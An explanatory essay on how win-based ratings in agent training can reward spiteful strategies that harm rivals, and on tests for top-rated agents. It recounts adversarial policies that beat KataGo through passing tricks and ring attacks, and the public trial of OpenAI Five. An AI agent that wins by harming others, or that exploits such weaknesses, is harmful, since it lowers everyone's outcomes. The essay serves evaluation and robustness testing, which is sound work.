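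Scoring highly and outscoring a rival are different goals when agents' scores can rise or fall together, as in trading, negotiating or gathering resources. *Spite* then means lowering one's own score in order to lower someone else's by more. In 1970 the biologist W. D. Hamilton asked whether an animal would ever be "ready to harm itself in order to harm another more". Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) show in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* that the answer depends on which others selection compares the animal with. Developers can unintentionally create the conditions for spite by having agents play for points and then recording only who got more.

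### Raiders and gatherers

Suppose two agents each gather food from their own field and collect 3 points per match on average. A *gatherer* does nothing else. A *raider* also tramples the other agent's field, which costs the raider 0.5 points in lost time and costs its opponent 2. The table gives the row agent's score:

| | Against a gatherer | Against a raider |
|---|---|---|
| **Gatherer** | 3 | 1 |
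| **Raider** | 2.5 | 0.5 |

An agent scores half a point more by gathering than by raiding, whichever type of opponent it faces. But a raider beats a gatherer by 2.5 to 1, so a rating based on wins ranks the raider higher. If the developer keeps copying the higher-rated agent, the pool ends up full of raiders that score 0.5 each, instead of the 3 each that gatherers would score together, and the decline doesn't show in their Elo ratings.

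Real matches also involve luck. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 3 points, the raider wins 69% of its matches against the gatherer, a lead of about 140 Elo points. A raider can also win most of its matches against a more skilled gatherer. A gatherer that collects 4 points from an untouched field gets only 2 against a raider, which still scores 2.5. The raider wins 57% of these matches, even though the better gatherer would score 1.5 points more than the raider against any third agent.

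Harming an opponent helps an agent most in close matches. The same 1.5-point swing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 69% against an equal opponent, but only from 97.7% to 99.4% against one it leads by 6 points. Matchmakers that pair agents of similar strength therefore create the matches in which raiding helps most.

Turning scores into wins also penalises some kinds of help. If an agent watered both fields, gaining 0.5 points for itself and 2 for its opponent, both would score more, but the helpful agent would usually lose.

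### How a larger pool dilutes harm

Ranking agents by average score removes most of this incentive, but not all of it, because a raider lowers the averages of the agents it competes with. Suppose $N$ agents all play one another once, and one of them is a raider. The raider averages 2.5 points. Each gatherer loses 2 points in one of its $N-1$ matches, so it averages $3-2/(N-1)$:

| Agents in the pool | Raider's average | Each gatherer's average |
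|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.50 | 2.33 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.78 |
| 32 | 2.50 | 2.94 |

More generally, suppose an action costs its user $c$ and harms one of the other $N-1$ agents by $h$. The average of the others falls by $h/(N-1)$, so the user gains ground on them if

$$\frac{h}{N-1}>c$$

With $c=0.5$ and $h=2$, this requires fewer than five agents. In the gathering game, the threshold does not depend on how many agents are already raiders.

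*Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) derives the same condition for animals and traces the reasoning to Hamilton's papers of 1970 and 1971. In its model of territory size, each unit of territory reduces an animal's fertility by $a$, and selection favours a size of $1/(aN)$, where $N$ is the population size. Doubling the population therefore halves the amount of territory that selection favours taking from others.

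Game theory has a matching result for *evolutionarily stable* strategies, which a rare alternative can't displace. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, found that in a finite population, players of such strategies act partly to lower their competitors' payoffs, and do so more in smaller populations. *Prejudice driven spite* (2025) reports the same trend under strong selection in a model of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

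Patel and colleagues object to calling such behaviour spite. By their definition, it is selfish because the animal's offspring face less competition. According to *Spite* (Foster, Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2001), Hamilton judged some cases the same way. For example, he considered male bower birds selfish when they wreck other males' bowers, because this reduces their competitors' breeding success. The raider could be called spiteful because it loses points, or selfish because it gains copies of itself.

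### Why pairwise ratings remove the dilution

A rating based on wins compares the raider with one opponent at a time, so $N-1$ is 1 and the condition becomes $h>c$, whatever the size of the pool. Among 1,000 gatherers, a single raider would have the lowest average score, 2.5 against 2.998 for the gatherers, but would be the favourite in every match.

Morgan and Steiglitz work this out for an infinite population. In the standard model of evolution, a strategy spreads if its average payoff is above the population's average. In theirs, two individuals meet, and the one with the lower payoff may switch to the other's strategy. If $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, and $a_{ij}$ is the payoff of $i$ against $j$, that share changes at the rate

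$$\dot x_i=x_i\sum_j x_j\,(a_{ij}-a_{ji})$$

When raiders make up a share $x$ of the population, that share changes at the rate $1.5\,x(1-x)$ under pairwise comparison. This is positive whenever both types are present, so raiders take over from any starting share, however small. Under the standard model, which selects on average payoff, the rate is $-0.5\,x(1-x)$, so raiders die out.

The two models can also be mixed, with weight $\alpha$ on pairwise comparison and $1-\alpha$ on the standard model. Selection then favours harming rivals when $\alpha h>c$, which for the raider means $\alpha>0.25$. The condition for average scores has the same form, with $1/(N-1)$ in place of $\alpha$.

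Morgan and Steiglitz simulated these mixtures with 1,000 individuals playing Hawk–Dove, a game about a resource worth 0.4. Two Doves share it, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight at a cost that leaves each with −0.1 on average. Each simulation reached the predicted number of Hawks from five different starting points. The last column follows from the payoffs:

| Weight on pairwise comparison | Hawks out of 1,000 | Average payoff per contest |
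|---|---|---|
| 0 | 667 | 0.067 |
| 0.1 | 815 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 | −0.1 |
| 0.4 | 1,000 | −0.1 |

A weight of only 0.1 wipes out nearly all of the population's gains. Morgan and Steiglitz expect the weight to be small in nature, where an animal's survival also depends on how it does against the whole population. A developer who selects only by head-to-head results sets it to 1. (Their model uses the difference between the two payoffs, while a win records only which was larger. The two rules favour the same agent in the gathering game.)

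In biology, Gardner and West's *Spite and the scale of competition* shows a similar effect. Local competition favours the evolution of spite, and a contest between two agents is about as local as competition can be.

Knock-out selection gives an idea of how quickly raiders could spread. *Purely competitive evolutionary dynamics for games* (Veller and Rajpaul, 2012) studies a population that splits into random pairs each round. One member's type takes both of the pair's places in the next round, with a probability proportional to that member's payoff within the pair. A type's payoff against itself makes no difference, because the type keeps both places anyway, so raiders aren't slowed by scoring only 0.5 points against each other. Against a gatherer, a raider takes both places with probability 2.5/3.5, or 71%. If raiders start as 1% of the population, they are a majority after 13 rounds and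 make up 99% after 22. By then, the average score has fallen from 2.98 to 0.52.

### What weakens the effect

An agent can't gain by harming rivals if agents have no way to affect one another's scores. In RoboPhD and Arena, agents work separately, so neither system rewards raiding, even though both rate agents by wins. Fixed tasks that each agent attempts alone also prevent agents from gaining this way.

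Fixed opponents from outside the pool also work if the developer ranks agents by points. A raider scores 2.5 against a reference bot that only gathers, while a gatherer scores 3. The bot's losses don't help the raider, because the bot isn't a candidate for selection. If the developer counts wins over the bot instead, the raider again ranks above the gatherer.

In this example, ranking by average score is enough to avoid favouring raiders if the pool has more than five agents. All agents must face the same opponents, because any agent scores 2 points less against a raider than against a gatherer. More damaging actions require larger pools. If trampling a field lowered the opponent's score by 10 points instead of 2, ranking by average score would favour it in any pool of up to 20 agents.

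Retaliation helps in repeated play, but how much it helps depends on what the rating records. Suppose a match lasts ten rounds, and a *retaliator* gathers until its opponent raids it, then raids in every later round:

| Match | First agent's total | Second agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| Raider against gatherer | 25 | 10 |
| Raider against retaliator | 7 | 5.5 |
| Retaliator against retaliator | 30 | 30 |

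Judged by score, raiding is now much worse than retaliating, since a raider gets 7 points against a retaliator, while another retaliator gets 30. Judged by wins, the raider still has the advantage, because its opponent never recovers the 1.5 points it lost in the first round. With the same luck as before in each round, retaliation cuts the raider's win rate from 94% to 56%.

Research on repeated games supports the result for scores. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, let learning rules evolve. In most classical two-player games, selfish learning was unstable, and selection on long-run payoffs favoured rules that also gave weight to the other player's payoff. Dixon, Wallis and Moss (2002) simulated pairs of firms that each set output in response to the other's previous output. When strategies spread according to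 their payoffs, the firms moved strongly towards collusion, as long as there wasn't too much noise. Neither result applies to a rating based on wins.

Shared outcomes remove the incentive to harm a partner. If the raider and its opponent were teammates and the developer rated them by their joint total, each raid would lower that total by 2.5 points. Raiding the opposing team would still be advantageous. If opponents each give the other a share $s$ of their points, the raider's lead is multiplied by $1-2s$, so the raider stays ahead until they split everything equally.

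### Nash averaging inherits the problem

Nash averaging changes how much each opponent counts, but not what counts as a win. If raiders beat gatherers 69% of the time, the equilibrium puts all its weight on raiders, and the gatherers score −0.81. Recording point differences instead of wins doesn't help, because the raider's entry against the gatherer is still positive, at +1.5.

Using raw scores in the calculation helps only some methods. The single-population version of α-Rank compares what two agents earn against each other, so it still ranks the raider higher. Deviation ratings, which measure what a player would gain by switching to an agent, give the gatherer 0 and the raider −0.5, matching the 0.5 that raiding takes off the raider's own score.

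### Experiments with relative and absolute rewards

The results for raiders were derived from invented payoffs, and the Hawk–Dove figures come from simulated individuals that can only copy one another. Experiments with participants that learn are a better test of whether relative rewards change behaviour.

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999), in *Imitation of Successful Behavior in Cournot Markets*, ran one with people. Two players repeatedly chose how much to produce, from 8 to 32 units, and a larger total lowered the price for both. If a player produced $q$ and the two together produced $Q$, that player's profit was

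$$q\,(240-4Q)+146$$

| Outputs | First player's profit | Second player's profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 1,746 | 1,746 |
| 25 and 20 | 1,646 | 1,346 |
| 30 and 30 | 146 | 146 |

When both players produce 20 units, neither can raise their own profit by changing output while the other stays at 20. A player who moves to 25 reduces their own profit by 100 and the rival's by 400, so the move, like raiding, hurts the rival more than the player who makes it.

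Each condition had 18 players in nine fixed pairs, who played for 22 periods and had a table showing the profits for every combination of outputs. In one condition, the researchers paid players in proportion to their profits. Average output over the last two periods was 18.2, and nobody produced more than 22. In the other, the researchers gave a fixed prize each period to whichever player earned more, and split it if they tied. Every player produced 30 in the last two periods, which cut profits to about 8% of what they would have been if each player had produced 20.

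The effect is very large, but it comes from a single session per condition. The players also knew the payment rule and could work out how to beat it, so the experiment shows what behaviour a relative reward encourages but doesn't show how copying spreads that behaviour.

The same experiment gives less reason to worry about copying. In two harder versions, the researchers withheld the profit table, paid players according to their profit, and marked the most profitable choice on screen after each period. If players had simply copied the winner, output should have approached 30. It averaged 23.4 and 22.4 in the last two periods, and Bosch-Domènech and Vriend concluded that people were reluctant to imitate. In population-based training, the algorithm does the copying, so this reluctance doesn't limit it.

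*An Illustration of the Essential Difference between Individual and Social Learning* (Vriend, 2000) compared two kinds of learning program in a similar market. Both used a genetic algorithm, which copies, recombines and randomly alters strategies, favouring the more profitable ones. Each firm's strategy competed with its rivals' strategies in the first version, and with alternatives in the firm's own collection in the second. The first version reached the low-profit competitive outcome, equivalent to 30 units each in the laboratory market, and the second reached the equivalent of 20.

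In the laboratory market, a player that moves from 20 to 25 earns 100 less but increases its share of the total profit from 50% to 55%. Selection against rivals rewards this move because the player's share rises, while selection among a firm's own strategies penalises it because the profit falls.

The second half of Vriend's result is in dispute. Arifovic and Maschek (2006) re-examined it in *Revisiting Individual Evolutionary Learning in the Cobweb Model* and noted that both kinds of learning had led to the competitive outcome in Arifovic's 1994 work. Vallee and Yildizoglu (2007) show one way this can happen in *Convergence in Finite Cournot Oligopoly with Social and Individual Learning*. If a firm estimates the profit from each strategy using last period's price, it ignores the effect of its own output on the price. Producing more then looks profitable until the firm reaches the competitive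 level, even though it never compares itself with a rival. Selecting an agent by its own score therefore protects against this outcome only if the score reflects what actually happens when the agent acts.

These market experiments didn't use Elo or neural networks, so applying their results to agents trained in a rated pool is an inference. Vriend's first version is the closest match, because it also copied strategies according to how well they did against their rivals.

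## Testing a top-rated agent before relying on it

A developer can find many of the faults described so far by testing the top-rated agent before releasing or copying it. I suggest five tests, in this order:

1. Have the candidate play a fixed set of old agents. It may have forgotten how to beat a style that none of its current rivals uses.
2. Have it play agents from separate training runs. It may have specialised in the habits of its own pool.
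3. Remove or duplicate members of the pool and recompute the ranking. The candidate's first place may depend on who happened to be in the pool.
4. Train a new opponent solely to beat the candidate. It may have a weakness that no existing agent exploits.
5. Where the task allows, measure something that doesn't depend on the opponent. The whole pool may have got worse, or the candidate may win by harming its rivals.

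### Old agents and outsiders

The old agents should differ from one another, and the developer should read each result separately, since an average can hide one bad match-up. Results against very weak opponents are of little use for judging which agent is better. McDonald and colleagues compared four training methods in the fighting game Footsies. Agents from all four ended up beating a random player about 85–95% of the time, but the methods' results differed when their agents played one another.

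A top-rated agent can lose heavily to an agent from another training run. After OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the code and the game. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, this agent, Rerun, used about 20% of the original's computing power and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five, which corresponds to a lead of more than 670 Elo points. Rerun was probably better at the game overall, since it learned by the same kind of self-play and did not train to exploit OpenAI Five. OpenAI Five had gone through more than twenty changes to its code and game during training, and its skill levelled off below Rerun's.

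### Recomputing the ranking

The third test needs no new games if the win matrix is complete. The developer refits the ratings after deleting each agent in turn, then after duplicating each agent in turn, and finally after merging each group of near-copies into one agent. If the candidate loses first place when one opponent is removed, its lead came largely from that opponent. A lead smaller than the sampling error is also unreliable, so the developer should bootstrap the games as well. The triple-sum test for cycles uses the same matrix. These tests cannot reveal a weakness against a style of play that no agent in the pool uses.

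### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

To look for such a weakness, the developer freezes the candidate and trains an *exploiter* against it, as AlphaStar's league did during training. The best-known example is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), which attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo searches ahead before each move, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches. The paper estimates that with 512 visits KataGo would have an Elo rating of about 4500, on a scale where the best human had 3845.

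They trained their exploiter, which they call an adversary, as follows:

1. The adversary starts from a random network and plays against a frozen KataGo. It learns only from its own moves, so that it doesn't copy KataGo's style.
2. When it searches ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It can run this network but can't see inside it.
3. It first faces early, weak checkpoints of KataGo. Each time its win rate passes a threshold, it moves on to a stronger checkpoint or one with more search.

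The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But training against the patched program produced a second adversary, which gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

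The second adversary also beat KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary is bad at Go. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at around 17 kyu, the level of a novice. One of the researchers, also a novice, beat it too. So human amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs. Playing any exploiter against mediocre players is also a good check, because one that beats the candidate but loses to them must have found a specific weakness rather than become a stronger player.

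People can also use the trick. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won another after giving the bot nine free stones. Others have used the ring attack against several more Go programs. The second test is therefore limited, because games between programs may never expose a shared weakness that none of them can exploit.

The cycle among KataGo, its adversary and a human amateur fits poorly with the spinning-top hypothesis, which implies that strong agents rarely form cycles. In Czarnecki and colleagues' simplest model, every agent in a higher layer of a game beats every agent in a lower one, so cycles can occur only within a layer. KataGo would then be in the same layer as its adversary and the amateur. Either KataGo is much further from perfect play than its rating suggests, or the model describes only agents that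 play reasonable Go.

### Why a high rating allows high exploitability

An Elo rating reflects an average over the opponents in the pool, while exploitability depends on the single worst opponent, who need not be in the pool at all. Suppose a champion beats each of 99 equally strong rivals 90% of the time. Elo then puts it 382 points above them. Now add an adversary that beats the champion 97% of the time but loses to every other agent 99% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, refitting the ratings gives:

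| | Rating relative to the 99 rivals |
|---|---|
| Champion before the adversary joins | +382 |
| Champion afterwards | +364 |
| Adversary | −678 |

The champion loses only 18 points and is still far ahead. Elo predicts that the adversary will win about one game in 400 against the champion, but the adversary wins 97 out of 100. The champion's exploitability is therefore at least 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94, on a scale where always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors scores 1.

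### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games, and it won none of its 50 games against a 2023 network using just 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits.

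Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. One was this same kind of practice in later versions of KataGo. Another was nine rounds in which an adversary learned to beat the program and the program then learned to beat the adversary. For the third, they trained a new program with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. New adversaries beat all three:

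| Defence | Program's visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. The other four adversaries used variants of the ring attack. People find these variants similar and about equally easy to stop, but learning to stop one didn't enable the program to stop the next.

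The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research by the institute FAR AI, reports that one ring attack on the December 2023 network won 65% of games at 4,096 visits but only 27% at 65,536. After the nine rounds, the final program also beat all eight adversaries from the earlier rounds, so a developer who tested it only against them would have concluded that it was safe.

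In ordinary play, KataGo is still extremely strong. 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026, but with a head start of two stones. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) puts the value of those stones at about 17 points. A month later, the Go champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by playing like an idiot, even after giving the program nine stones, according to 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). Because this was a remark rather than a match record, it doesn't show how well the trick works against the newest networks. But it fits what the expert on Wang's team had done, and it suggests that the weakness remains after several years of attempts to fix it.

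Exploiters also succeed in other games. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training them against frozen agents that had been trained with several methods, including league training and policy-space response oracles. Agents from these two methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but the exploiters eventually won more than half their games against agents from every method.

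### OpenAI Five's public trial

Developers can also let the public look for weaknesses. OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to all comers for four days in April 2019, partly to see whether creative play could beat it consistently:

| | |
|---|---|
| Teams | 3,193 |
| Games | 7,257 |
| Wins for OpenAI Five | 7,215 (99.4%) |
| Of which the human team abandoned the game | 3,140 |
| Losses | 42, to 29 teams |

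OpenAI counted abandoned games as wins because people often quit when they were losing, though a few probably left for technical or personal reasons. Excluding those games makes little difference to the result, since OpenAI Five won 4,075 of the other 4,117 (99.0%).

OpenAI Five's 42 losses are more informative. Only 29 teams beat it, so 13 of the wins went to teams that had already won once. The average team played 2.3 games. If OpenAI Five had the same 0.6% chance of losing each game and all teams had played about equally often, even one repeat win would have been unlikely. Some teams were therefore much better than the rest, played far more games, or had found something that worked more than once. Watching the lost games would show whether the same tactic recurs. Czarnecki and colleagues do mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five.

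A 99.4% win rate shows that few of the people who played that week could beat the agent, but it may still have a repeatable weakness. An agent that always loses to one trick and wins every other game would win 99.4% of its games if opponents used the trick in 0.6% of them, but only 50% if they learned about the trick and used it in half. Years of public use may not expose such a trick. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weaknesses they found.

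### When the exploiter fails

An exploiter, an agent trained to beat the candidate, gives only a lower bound on the candidate's exploitability. If the exploiter rarely wins, the candidate may be robust, or the training may have failed to find a strategy that beats it.

The nine rounds of attack and defence include clear examples of training that got stuck. Three adversaries did fairly badly against the versions of the program they had trained to beat, so those versions looked robust. The last adversary, which trained for longer, beat all of those versions, even when they used a lot of search. How robust the final version looked also depended heavily on the adversary. One adversary won just 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits, while another won 42% at 65,536 visits, even though the extra search should have made the program harder to beat.

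Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the candidate has a serious weakness, and that an exploiter would find such a weakness 60% of the time. If the exploiter fails, the chance of a weakness falls to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.4}{0.5\times0.4+0.5}\approx 29\%$$

Three independent failures would lower it to 6%. But exploiters that use the same training method and starting network tend to get stuck in the same places, so three failures usually lower it by less. Varying the starting point helps. Tseng and colleagues found the trick with the two stones by starting from an early, less specialised adversary.

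Exploiters are more useful for comparing checkpoints. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) does this for Solly, an agent that plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a checkpoint from early in training, and less and less against later ones. This suggests that Solly became more robust, although part of the decline could come from its weaknesses becoming too subtle for small exploiters to find.

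### Measures that don't depend on the opponent

Some games have positions with a known best move, and a developer can count how often the candidate finds it. The Go expert on Wang's team picked ten positions from lost games in which KataGo had its last chance to win. With 1,600 search visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten. With 500,000, it found a winning move in eight. In five other positions, from games it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. These tests show much more precisely than a win rate what extra search can fix.

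In games like the raiders' and gatherers', the developer should also record the candidate's average score against a fixed opponent, to catch an agent that wins by harming its rivals. Many games have no score beyond winning and losing, and in those the developer has to skip this test.

### What to drop when games are expensive

Training an exploiter usually takes far more computing power than the other tests. The second KataGo adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo, but used 14% as much computing power because KataGo searched so much in the later games. A developer can stop sooner. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much computing power as KataGo, already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. Attacking the candidate without search first is also worthwhile, since that is how the 0.13% adversary found the passing trick.

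I would cut costs in this order:

- First, drop games against recent checkpoints from the candidate's own run. They play much like the candidate, and the pool usually contains their results already.
- Next, play fewer games against each remaining opponent. A hundred games are enough to find a serious weakness.
- After that, borrow existing programs as outsiders instead of training new ones.

Whether to drop the exploiter depends on who will play the agent. If the agent will only be a practice opponent inside one project, the exploiter can be the first test dropped, because it takes the most resources. If the public can practise against the agent, somebody will look for its weaknesses anyway, so the exploiter should be the last one dropped. Recomputing the ranking takes almost no resources and should always be kept.

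### Choosing between two checkpoints

Suppose a developer has to release either checkpoint X or checkpoint Y. They have played the same 20 rivals, and 12 of those are near-copies of one agent. X beats the copies 80% of the time and the other eight rivals 55% of the time. Y beats them 70% and 65% of the time. All other games in the pool, including those between X and Y, are even. X therefore wins 70% of its games against the rivals and Y wins 68%, which puts X 15 Elo points ahead. The developer runs all five tests:

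| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Ten old checkpoints, average win rate | 84% | 82% |
| Ten old checkpoints, lowest win rate | 47% | 71% |
| Three agents from separate runs, average win rate | 44% | 52% |
| Elo lead after merging the 12 copies into one | – | 46 |
| Win rate against the best of three exploiters | 7% | 36% |
| Solved endgame positions, out of 500 | 431 | 424 |

X's 47% comes from 200 games, and the lowest of ten results is usually partly bad luck, so the developer has X play 400 more games against that old checkpoint. X wins 46% of them, so the weakness is real. Y also does better than X against the agents from separate runs, by about four standard errors, with each playing 1,200 games. Merging the copies shows that X's lead came from beating one style that made up most of the pool. The endgame scores are too close to show which agent is better.

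The exploiters beat both checkpoints, but they beat X much more often. Suppose a share $q$ of future opponents know how to exploit whichever checkpoint the developer releases, and the rest play like the original pool. X is then the better choice only if

$$0.70(1-q)+0.07q>0.68(1-q)+0.36q$$

which means that $q$ must be below about 6.5%. If the rest play like the agents from separate runs instead, Y is better whatever $q$ is. The developer should release Y unless future opponents will closely resemble the original pool and have little chance to practise.

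The six exploiters took 300,000 games in total, 50,000 each, while all the other new matches took 6,800. The developer could have avoided half of the 300,000 by training exploiters only against Y, which the first three tests already favoured. The other half would still have been worth playing, because they showed that Y loses 64% of its games to the best exploiter trained against it. If the developer trains Y to fix this, the next test needs a newly trained exploiter, since Y will have learned to beat the old one.
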